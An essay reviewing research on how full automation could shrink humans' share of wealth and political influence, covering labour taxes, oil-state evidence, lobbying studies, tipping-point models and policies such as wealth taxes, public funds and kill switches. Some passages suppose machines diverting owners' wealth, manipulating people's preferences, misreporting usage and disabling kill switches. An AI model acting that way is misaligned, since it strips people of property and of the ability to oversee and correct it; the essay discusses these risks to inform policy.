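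Governments also depend on taxing what people earn. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, give a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a fraction of GDP:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε is an elasticity that governs the size of the taxable labour base. If ε is one, the ceiling is 37.5% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, 9% when it receives 90%, and 1% when it receives 99%.

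A government could tax capital instead, but capital owners have less bargaining power than workers in one respect. A worker who feels cheated can work less, while a factory can produce just as much after the state confiscates it. Owners can threaten to invest elsewhere, and Trammell expects this threat to get stronger. An investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries could send all new investment to one of them. At a 5% return, she would need about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. At a 100% return, she would need at most a year.

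Rulers have also needed people to fight for them, and soldiers sometimes refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A robot army that always obeys its commander would remove that check. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how an earlier change in weapons spread power more widely. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield, but iron was common enough to arm large numbers of infantry. Robot soldiers could concentrate power again if only a few people controlled them.

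Automation doesn't directly affect the right to vote, since people who live on dividends have the same vote as people who work for wages. But voters depend on officials, courts and police to carry out their choices. If machines did all of this work, an elected government could become unable to oversee it, like shareholders who can't oversee their managers.

Of these sources of influence, only wealth depends directly on the human share of resources. Strikes and taxes on wages could stop giving people influence even while humans still owned everything. Human influence could therefore fall well before ownership does, and whatever influence remained would depend heavily on whether elections still worked.

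### Why governments might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose control of society without any machine suddenly seizing power. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need their participation. For example, a government that treats its people badly enough runs short of taxes and soldiers. AI could weaken both kinds of influence as it gradually replaces people. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need.

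If people lose influence in one part of society, they could lose it in others as a result. For example, a firm with few employees could spend its profits on lobbying for weaker rules, and people who talk mostly to machines might come to see those rules as old-fashioned. These mechanisms are plausible, but their strength is unknown because there is no automated society to study.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. This could easily be wrong, because voters who lost their jobs early might elect a government that slowed automation, or a breakdown in society might stop the investment that AI depends on.

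Drago and Laine argue that a state funded by taxes on workers has a selfish reason to build schools and run honest courts, because productive people pay more tax. If its revenue came from AI companies instead, that reason would disappear. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be poorer and worse governed than countries with more varied economies.

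They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If other rich countries started to depend on revenue from AI as these two depend on oil, the resource curse would be taking hold.

Competition between countries could make this worse. Suppose the return on capital is 20%, and one country spends a quarter of this income on its citizens while its rival reinvests everything. The rival's economy grows five percentage points faster and doubles in size relative to the first country's every 14 years. A government might cut support for its citizens out of fear of its rival, even if it cared about them.

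Pensioners don't fit this theory well. Most will never work again, yet rich democracies spend about 8% of GDP on public pensions. So governments can support people for decades without needing their work, at least while those people can vote and workers identify with them, as they do with the retirees in Hanson's comparison.

### What oil states show

Oil states offer a partial test of the intelligence curse because their governments can get revenue from oil instead of from workers. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Each also received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in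 Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear revolt. Those who faced a credible threat, as Oman's did, built welfare states, while those who felt safe kept the money. People in an automated autocracy might therefore receive little, since surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who becomes generous out of fear can go back to repression.

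Two countries are too few to establish a general pattern, but in 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997. He found that those that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low and pay for repression, and that oil wealth doesn't bring the education and specialised work that help people organise. An automated economy might have all of these effects.

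Oil-rich countries might have been undemocratic even without oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to account for this by using data from 1800 to 2006 and models that allow for fixed differences between countries. They found no general tendency for resources to make countries less democratic. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied heavily on natural resources, they concluded that only eight might have suffered a resource curse.

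In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil's effects. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies also took most of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and began to rely on oil revenue.

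From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it democratized more than twice as often as those with it. If "significant" means $500 per person instead of $100, their rate was five times as high. The effect of oil after 1980 also appears in Haber and Menaldo's own models, and it doesn't depend on which year between 1982 and 1990 marks the turning point.

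Andersen and Ross also criticise how Haber and Menaldo interpreted the 53 countries. Most of these countries became more democratic, but so did the rest of the world. Finding the effect of oil requires comparing them with countries that had none, which moved much further towards democracy.

The later analysis is more convincing, though geography could explain part of the result. Andersen and Ross follow eleven countries that were already significant producers in 1960, six of them around the Persian Gulf. Something else about that region after 1980, such as its wars or foreign support for its monarchies, might have kept those six from changing. Models that allow for fixed differences between countries can't rule this out, because the differences may have grown over time. Ross's own review of the wider research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), nonetheless finds robust evidence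 that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

This evidence is mostly about autocracies that stay autocratic, and it gives much less reason to expect established democracies to collapse. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy when it found oil, and its national fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. Oil also leaves people with more power than full automation would, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials.

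### How far policy follows wealth

If machines came to control most wealth, the effect on policy would depend on how much influence money buys. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known US study of this in 2014. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of people in the middle of the income distribution, people at the 90th percentile, and organised interest groups.

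In a model that included all three, the views of affluent people had a large effect, and those of middle-income people had almost no separate effect. A proposal had about an 18% chance of adoption if a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about a 45% chance if four fifths did.

Critics replied that affluent and middle-income people usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell whose opinion matters. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group got its way 47% of the time. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to show that Gilens and Page's method could miss real influence by average citizens.

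A 53% success rate suggests that influence is much less concentrated than ownership. The richest tenth of American households own 93% of the public company shares held by households, according to Trammell. If influence followed share ownership, everyone else would almost never win. But the study compares middle-income people with the comfortably well-off, and it provides little evidence about billionaires or about lobbies that care intensely about an obscure rule. Its data also come from a country where politicians needed votes and workers still had jobs.

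Economists often model contests for influence with a formula that can represent several possibilities:

I = h^γ/(h^γ + (1 − h)^γ).

Here I is human influence, h is the human share, and both sides spend in proportion to their wealth. The number γ measures how much a spending advantage counts. In the last column of the table, human voters decide half of policy regardless of spending, and the other half follows wealth.

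| Human share of wealth | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | Votes decide half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 37% | 25% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% | 1% | 55% |

Political advertising probably has diminishing returns, since the tenth advert changes fewer minds than the first, so elections may be closest to γ = 1/2. In a war, or a legal battle that the better-funded side nearly always wins, γ could be well above one. Human influence would then stay high while humans were richer than machines and collapse soon after machines became richer.

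AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics, but humans direct the money. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political funds with over $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stricter rules. Together these sums are under 1% of the roughly $15 billion that candidates and outside groups spent on the 2024 federal elections, but they are large for a single issue. Because the two groups support opposing policies, their spending partly cancels out. That might not happen if machine-run firms all sought the same rules.

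### Whether democracy can outlast useful work

Trammell thinks that democracy could survive full automation, and that sharing wealth would then be easier for democracies than it is now. Governments today let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage hard work, which would be unnecessary if machines did the work. Voters also tend to see inherited capital as less deserved than wages, so they might object less to taxing it.

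Many scholars would doubt the first of these claims. According to a common account of how democracy spread, industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise, and political power followed. If AI took away that economic power, workers might lose the vote too.

Trammell replies that power can come from being necessary for production or from being able to destroy things. People who produce nothing could still have the power to destroy, and AI might spread that power more widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. He hopes society could give everyone enough power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world. He compares this to people having to go to the gym once physical work no longer kept them fit.

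A commenter on the essay, who apparently co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, finds this unconvincing. Biological weapons kill humans, so they threaten a state less as it relies more on machines. If the threat did work, a state would have a strong reason to watch its citizens closely or keep their numbers down. The commenter also thinks human control of the state depends on human officials, human soldiers and the possibility of revolt, among other things, and that these would weaken at about the same time as the labour share falls.

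The ability to destroy is also a poor substitute for a vote because it gives the most power to the people most willing to use it. If one person in a million were prepared to release a virus, that would be 8,000 people worldwide, and they wouldn't represent anyone else. Trammell's distinction applies better to milder powers, such as human control over the electricity supply to data centres. A majority could use that kind of power without killing anyone, but somebody would have to set it up before machines ran the grid.

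### Secure property and stable preferences

Growth models usually take property rights for granted, but owning shares or land mostly means that a government or company records the ownership in a database and that courts and police will enforce it. An owner whom the state no longer needs or fears depends on the state's goodwill to keep their property. The human share of wealth and human political influence therefore depend on each other.

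In the early 1970s, foreign oil companies had signed contracts, owned the wells and pipelines, and knew how to run them, but they were far away and the host governments controlled the territory. Nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976, and almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized foreign companies' assets. If machines staffed the police and the courts, human shareholders might be in a similar position to those companies. Machines would still have reasons to respect property, since they would need contracts among themselves. But this might not protect human owners, because the oil states also kept using contracts after they had taken the wells.

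Models also usually assume that people know what they want and that their wants don't change much. The same commenter on Trammell's essay objects that culture shapes preferences, and that neither capital nor democracy would protect people if machines shaped culture in harmful ways. Parents can often change what a five-year-old wants by explaining things or suggesting something new. Machines that understood the world much better than adults do might have similar power over adults. They might persuade people to hand over their wealth or vote for machine government without any formal safeguard failing.

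This would also make the human share harder to measure. Suppose humans control 90% of all wealth, but an AI adviser chooses what each owner comes to want. The human share, h, is defined by who makes the decisions, so it would still be 90%, but that number would no longer mean much.

These objections weaken some results more than others. The labour share can fall to zero and growth can speed up no matter who owns the machines or whether people's tastes are their own. Forecasts about who ends up rich, such as Trammell's prediction that the most patient investors will come to own nearly everything, do depend on secure property. The law can also partly protect people's preferences. Liberal societies already restrict gambling, addictive drugs and the ways adults can influence children, and they could restrict persuasion by machines without giving up freedom in general.

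### Digital minds as voters

If digital minds could vote, humans could lose political control while they still owned nearly everything. With a thousand digital minds per human and one vote each, humans would have 0.1% of the vote. They would probably then lose their ownership too, since such an electorate could easily vote for a tax like the one described earlier, which takes a share of income from wealth and pays it out equally to every mind.

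Shulman and Bostrom saw the copying of minds as a problem for an equal basic income, and it is also a problem for equal votes. If it cost $10 to run a copy through polling day, anyone with $100 million could add 10 million voters. The copies would at first share the original's opinions, so the buyer would know how they would vote. A company that trained new minds could choose their opinions.

A waiting period wouldn't help much if it were measured in experienced time. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a person would live through 18 years in less than a week. Another possibility is to divide the original's vote among its copies, so that a thousand copies would each have a thousandth of a vote. This would remove the reward for copying, but a copy that had lived its own life for 50 years would still have almost no say. The rule also doesn't cover minds that aren't copies of anyone.

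Governments could let only humans vote. If digital minds have interests that matter morally, this would be unjust to most of the population. It might also be unstable. White South Africans kept power almost entirely to themselves for most of the twentieth century, but their economy depended on the workers they excluded, whose strikes helped end the system. Digital minds that did all the work would have the bargaining power that humans had lost. Digital minds that wanted nothing for themselves wouldn't use it, so the risk of instability depends on what kinds of minds people build.

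### How small losses could grow

Influence affects taxes and property rules, which affect the human share, which in turn affects influence. The share equation can include this loop. Suppose human wealth would grow two percentage points a year more slowly than machine wealth if politics favoured neither side. Suppose also that a side with complete control of policy could shift the difference by five points in its favour, and that smaller advantages count in proportion. Then

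a − b = −0.02 + 0.05(2I − 1).

Humans need 70% of political influence for their wealth to grow as fast as the machines'. If their influence equals their share of wealth and there is no leakage, 70% is a tipping point. A human share that starts at 72% rises to 90% in about 140 years. One that starts at 68% falls to 50% in about a century and then to 10% in another 56 years. The fall from 50% to 10% would take 110 years if politics were neutral.

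Leakage can remove the safe side of the tipping point. If humans start with 90% of all wealth and 0.2% of their wealth passes to machine control each year, their share stays at 90%. At 0.25%, their share keeps falling, though it takes about 550 years to reach 50%. At 1%, it reaches 50% in 54 years.

Votes make the loop less dangerous. If human voters decide half of policy regardless of their wealth, humans have 70% of influence when they own 40% of wealth, so the tipping point drops from 70% to 40% of wealth. They could then lose half of all wealth and still use their votes to regain a majority of it. If human votes decided everything, there would be no tipping point, and without leakage the human share of wealth would rise from any level above zero.

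All the rates in this example are invented, and real politics changes less smoothly. A constitution can keep a rule in place long after its supporters have lost their majority, and a crisis can overturn a rule that seemed secure. Governments might also react to a falling human share before the decline makes them less dependent on voters. They can do this only while people have influence, so Irwin and colleagues want countries to pass taxes on AI before automation removes governments' reason to do so.

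## Policies that could hold the human share up

A government that wanted to stop the human share from falling could make human wealth grow faster relative to machine wealth, reduce leakage, or bring machine-controlled wealth back under human control. If a fraction μ of machine-controlled wealth comes back each year, the share equation becomes

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(a − b) − λh + μ(1 − h).

As in the earlier example, the human share settles at 75% from any starting point if human and machine wealth grow at the same rate, 1% of human wealth leaks to machines each year, and humans recapture 3% of machine wealth each year. Humans who had fallen to 10% of all wealth would be back at 50% in about 24 years. If machine wealth grew two percentage points a year faster than human wealth, with the same leak and recapture, the human share would settle at about 63%.

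No government has tried to recapture wealth from machines. The evidence comes from theory, one detailed simulation, and experience with taxing multinational companies.

### Equality among people is a different goal

Most proposals for an automated economy aim to reduce inequality among people. In a September 2026 survey, Growiec and colleagues judge each policy by how much it evens out ownership and income among humans. They rank universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital stock, highest because it equalises ownership itself, while a basic income funded by capital taxes equalises only incomes.

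This ranking doesn't show which policies protect humans against machines. Growiec and colleagues point out that machine ownership, like foreign ownership, can lower measured inequality among people because it leaves them less capital to hold unequally. Measured inequality would be zero in a country whose citizens had lost everything to machines.

The table separates the two effects. The last column follows from the share equation and compares each measure with doing nothing.

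| Measure | Inequality among people | Human share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Spread human-owned shares equally | Lower | Unchanged, or lower if the new owners spend more |
| Take shares from machine-controlled firms and give them to people | Lower | Higher |
| Tax all wealth and pay people a basic income | Lower | Higher if people save some of it, because machines pay but don't receive |
| Tax inheritances | Lower | Unchanged, or lower if heirs would have saved more |
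| Tax land and pay people the proceeds | Lower | Higher only if machines control land |
| Limit what machines may own or run | Little change | Higher if the limit doesn't slow human wealth much |
| Make every large fund spend a minimum | Lower | Higher if machines had been saving more |

Some egalitarian policies could reduce the human share. If a tenth of human wealth belongs to people who save as much as machines do, those people can hold the long-run human share at about 47%. But even they would fall behind under a wealth tax that only humans paid. Trammell favours taxing large inheritances because people care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend themselves, so the tax does less to discourage saving than other capital taxes do. However, machine-run funds are never inherited, so only humans would pay it.

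### Public ownership and the control it gives

Universal basic capital would give each person shares to own directly, which could be in an index fund or in AI companies. A sovereign wealth fund instead holds shares on everyone's behalf. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, and Norway's helps pay for public services.

Either scheme raises the human share only if it acquires wealth that machines control or would have come to control, or makes people save more. Taxing some humans to buy shares from rich ones does neither. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who argue for an equity tax that would create public ownership in AI companies. If such a tax also covered new firms, it would give the public a stake in companies that index funds miss. In the earlier example, humans had only 50% of all wealth by the time new machine-controlled firms were worth as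 much as old human-owned ones. If the public had received 30% of every new firm at its founding, humans would have had 65%.

People also have to keep the shares. Growiec and colleagues argue that nobody should be able to sell or accumulate basic capital, because the scheme would otherwise stop reducing inequality. A ban on sales would also keep people from selling to machine-run funds, but it wouldn't make them save the dividends. If a public fund earned the same return as machine-controlled funds but paid out 4% of its value each year while they paid out nothing, its wealth relative to theirs would halve about every 17 years.

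Who decides how the capital is used matters as much as who owns it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay, arrange proposals by how much control they give people:

- Philanthropy gives no control, because people depend on the continued generosity of those who own the robots.
- A basic income leaves people with only their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate firms.
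- A sovereign wealth fund lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a firm moves abroad.
- Universal basic capital lets citizens vote the shares and collect the dividends themselves.
- Universal basic capital with "kill switches" also lets people redirect, stop or destroy particular machines, much as workers can now withdraw their labour.

The order isn't strict. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than millions of small holdings. This seems especially likely when supervision is hard, because a large fund can afford to inspect managers and a small shareholder can't. But a fund that machines ran without supervision would itself be self-directed capital, even if every citizen owned part of it.

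A government could also pay people cash and let them choose whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might not. People might save too little, a public fund could invest and vote more cheaply, and wide ownership might protect everyone from domination by a few owners. The last reason applies strongly to the human share, because someone who sells her shares to a machine-run fund gets the full price, while the loss of human influence falls on everyone.

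### Taxing capital

A wealth tax could move wealth from machines to humans without anyone having to work out which wealth machines control. Suppose a government taxes all wealth at 3% a year and pays the proceeds to humans. Humans as a group get back the tax they paid, plus 3% of machine wealth. This works as long as the tax office can find the wealth and digital minds don't also receive the payments.

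The tax works best if people save all the proceeds. If they save only as much as they paid in tax, it still slows the growth of machine wealth. With equal growth before tax and a 1% leak, the human share settles at 67%, compared with 75% if they save everything. If they spend all the proceeds, the tax slows human wealth as much as machine wealth, and the leak eventually takes the human share to zero.

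When people do save the proceeds, the yearly tax needed to hold the human share steady is

μ = h(b − a) + λh/(1 − h).

Suppose humans reinvest half their returns, machines reinvest all of theirs, and no tax revenue is lost. Holding the human share at 90% then requires an annual tax of 18% of machine wealth when the return is 40%, but only 1.35% when it is 3%. Both taxes equal 45% of what the machines earn, so lower returns don't reduce the tax as a fraction of income.

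With leakage, low returns make the policy much harder. A 1% leak adds 9 percentage points to the required tax. At a 40% return, the total tax is about two thirds of machine income. At a 3% return, it is more than three times machine income, so the government would have to take over part of the machines' capital every year. A less ambitious target, holding the human share at 50%, would take 58% of machine income at the 3% return.

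The tax also has to reach profits that machines reinvest. According to Growiec and colleagues, Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes while the labour share is declining, because a constant tax on consumption doesn't discourage investment. But Korinek and Lockwood think governments would need to tax capital directly if machines used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. A machine-run fund that bought only more computers would pay no consumption tax.

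Token taxes have a similar weakness. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage to the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Purchases by businesses would be exempt, so the tax would miss most activity in an economy where machine-run firms mainly traded with each other. Irwin and colleagues intend the tax for an earlier stage, when people are still the main consumers. Growiec and colleagues expect software's share of income to fall toward zero once physical hardware limits growth, which would leave a token tax with little to collect.

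### A simulation of taxes on an outside owner

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world over 600 periods as machines take over most tasks. Every payment is somebody else's income, so the simulation can't create or lose money by mistake. Wealth becomes unequal because some households persistently earn higher returns than others.

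The first set of experiments measures inequality among people. A wealth tax of 2% a year lowers the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax that funds a basic income leaves it at 0.58. The wealth tax looks unrealistically smooth because the state takes shares at book value without affecting their price, and Wossnig treats the size of the effect as an upper bound.

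In a second set of experiments, more relevant to the human share, a foreign company owns the AI, collects licence fees worth about 13% of the country's output, and uses them to buy local capital. Ordinary corporation tax collects little from these fees because local firms deduct them as a cost. The table shows how much of the country's capital foreigners end up owning.

| Policy | Foreign share of capital |
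|---|---|
| No tax on the AI or robots | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to citizens | 40% |

The owner in this simulation is a foreign company, but a machine-controlled firm that reinvested its profits would have the same effect on local ownership. The robot tax does little because competition has already driven down the return on robots, while the lasting profit comes from the AI. The levy on AI revenue and the tax on licence fees raise similar amounts, but the licence fee tax probably protects local ownership better because it falls entirely on the money the company uses for its purchases.

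The 69% figure depends on the company spending all its fees on local assets. If it instead used them to buy goods and shipped those home, it would end up owning nothing, though the country's output would be roughly 30% lower. Complete reinvestment is an extreme assumption for a foreign company but a natural one for machines whose goal is to accumulate capital. The size of the fees is also an assumption. If they rose to a quarter of output, the foreign share without a tax would reach about 82%.

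In a version of the model without licence fees, Wossnig tests a tax that foreign owners pay in cash on profits they withdraw and in new shares on profits they reinvest. A tax on dividends alone would have raised almost nothing during the growth phase. With a 50% tax, the foreign stake falls from 60% to below 5% after about 113 periods, compared with 170 without the tax. In this model, the tax only speeds up a buyout by local savers that would have happened anyway. It would matter more if machines saved more than people did.

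### Land taxes and permits

Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, and landlords can't move it abroad. But as Trammell points out, nobody would want to own land if the tax exceeded its rent. Resource taxes therefore can't raise more than the total rent, which is about 5% of income today, excluding urban land. It is also hard to tax only the land, because the value of a field is hard to separate from the value of its irrigation system.

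A land tax would become much more useful if physical limits began to constrain growth. If machines had bought all the land, a tax that took the whole rent and paid it to people would give humans as much income as owning the land. In the invented economy described earlier, after capital grows twenty-fold, rent is half of all income if the elasticity is one half, but still only 5% in the Cobb-Douglas case. A permanent public claim on rent would also protect people who sold their land too early.

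A government could create a similar source of income before physical limits create one. Growiec and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Larsen and others, called "Plan A", in which countries cap the total production of robots and computing power. Companies would bid for tradable permits, and citizens would receive the revenue. The cap would make robots a fixed resource by law, and the state would collect the rent. Growiec and colleagues think permits would be harder to evade than a capital tax because companies must buy them before they build. However, the cap would also limit growth.

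### Limits on ownership and spending

A law against self-directed capital would aim to reduce leakage. It could require every firm to have a human owner with the power to inspect and replace its manager. Machines could still pay people to pose as owners and sign documents, so the law would have to test whether the owner really made decisions.

Real supervision would cost something. Suppose it stops a 1% leak but slows the growth of human wealth by two percentage points a year. Starting from 90%, the human share would take 110 years to fall to half with supervision and 59 years without it. Supervision would reduce the human share least when machines control almost nothing. Once humans held less than half of all wealth, it would reduce their share faster than the leak would, because a large machine sector would be growing without that burden.

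Spending rules instead change how fast wealth grows. Trammell suggests requiring individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must. This would work like a 100% tax on saving above a threshold. If humans spent 4% of their wealth each year and the law made machine-run funds do the same, the gap between their growth rates would disappear. But a fund might count research or new computers as spending. A rule that counted only payments to people would avoid this, though it would be a tax on machine wealth.

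Trammell also raises the idea of a maximum spending rate, to stop people from running down assets that they and their heirs will always need. This would help the human share without requiring any power over machines. But it would also stop people from spending their own money above the limit, even if they badly needed to.

### Capital that moves away

The main obstacle to taxing capital is that owners can invest elsewhere, and high returns would let them do so faster. Trammell adds that factories today need workers with the right skills, while robot factories could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space.

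Tax havens could also become too powerful to punish. The United States pushed Switzerland to give up bank secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on payments to banks that hid American customers. That worked because Switzerland's economy was small. Suppose the return on capital is 40%, owners reinvest all their after-tax income, and every country except one haven taxes capital income at 25% and spends the revenue. Capital then grows 40% a year in the haven and 30% elsewhere. If the haven starts with 1% of the world's capital, it will have as much as all the other countries combined after about 46 years, even if no existing capital moves there.

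Taxing AI where people use it avoids part of this problem. In Wossnig's simulation, the levy on AI revenue raises about 3.7% of output whether all the computers or only a fifth of them are in the country. The company can still reduce its tax bill by recording its fees in a low-tax country. When the simulation includes this, revenue from the full set of taxes falls from 7.6% to 5.3% of output, and the company's share of local capital rises from 34% to 48%. Governments may also retaliate on behalf of their companies. For example, Canada repealed its digital services tax under American pressure.

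Public ownership of shares is another partial answer, because a public fund keeps its dividends when a company moves abroad. But the company's managers could still start a new firm there in which the public owned no shares. Taxes on local use also depend on machine-run firms selling to humans. A firm that sold only to other machines could ignore a country's threat to close its market.

The remaining option is a global agreement, but every country would have a strong reason to leave it, since the one with the lowest tax could attract much of the world's capital. Trammell has a "tenuous hope" that AI could help by detecting cheating quickly and making threats of punishment credible.

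### The case against holding the share up

Protecting the human share could leave people poorer. In the AK model, an economy that reinvests half its output might grow at 15% a year. If taxes reduced reinvestment to 40% of output, growth would fall to 10%. After 20 years, humans would be richer with 40% of the faster-growing economy than with 90% of the slower one. Trammell notes that reducing reinvestment would slow growth more than it does today, when long-run growth depends mainly on labour-saving technology rather than the saving rate.

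The cost of a tax depends on how the revenue is used. A public fund that reinvested everything it received wouldn't reduce total saving. But high taxes might discourage companies from using their best technology. In Wossnig's simulation, output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level when the AI owner can respond this way. Revenue still rises with the tax rate up to 40%, the highest rate tested. The simulation caps the output lost to the tax in each period, so it doesn't show that higher taxes would be safe.

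Enforcement might also depend on the machines that are supposed to pay. AI companies can misreport how many tokens they process, so Irwin and colleagues want cloud computing companies to check the figures. If a check failed, the cloud company would charge a standard amount based on average use, then inspect the AI system itself if necessary. This gives little protection if the machines running the AI company, the cloud company and the tax office have similar aims.

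Kill switches would let people enforce their claims without relying on machine officials. But a switch that can shut down a power station is dangerous in the wrong hands, and Trammell and Ho warn of immense risks if governments handled such switches badly. Machines that maintained the switches might also be able to disable them. Governments would have the best chance of building reliable controls while people still understood the equipment. Acting early also helps with ordinary taxes. Wossnig finds that each further delay in introducing a wealth tax raises final inequality by more than the previous delay did.

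If digital minds matter morally, taxing them to support humans could be deeply unfair. Suppose 8 billion humans hold 75% of all wealth and 8 trillion digital minds hold the rest. The average human then has 3,000 times as much as the average mind. A tax on the minds to preserve this division would be hard to defend on the usual grounds for redistribution.

The objection that taxing machine wealth is unfair is weaker when a machine manager has diverted money from the firm's owners, because taking it back only restores their property. It is much stronger when a digital mind has earned and saved its wages. A government could exempt small holdings, but a rich mind could then avoid the tax by dividing its fortune among thousands of copies of itself. Taxing only firms whose wealth supported no conscious minds would avoid the unfairness, but only if the government could identify them.
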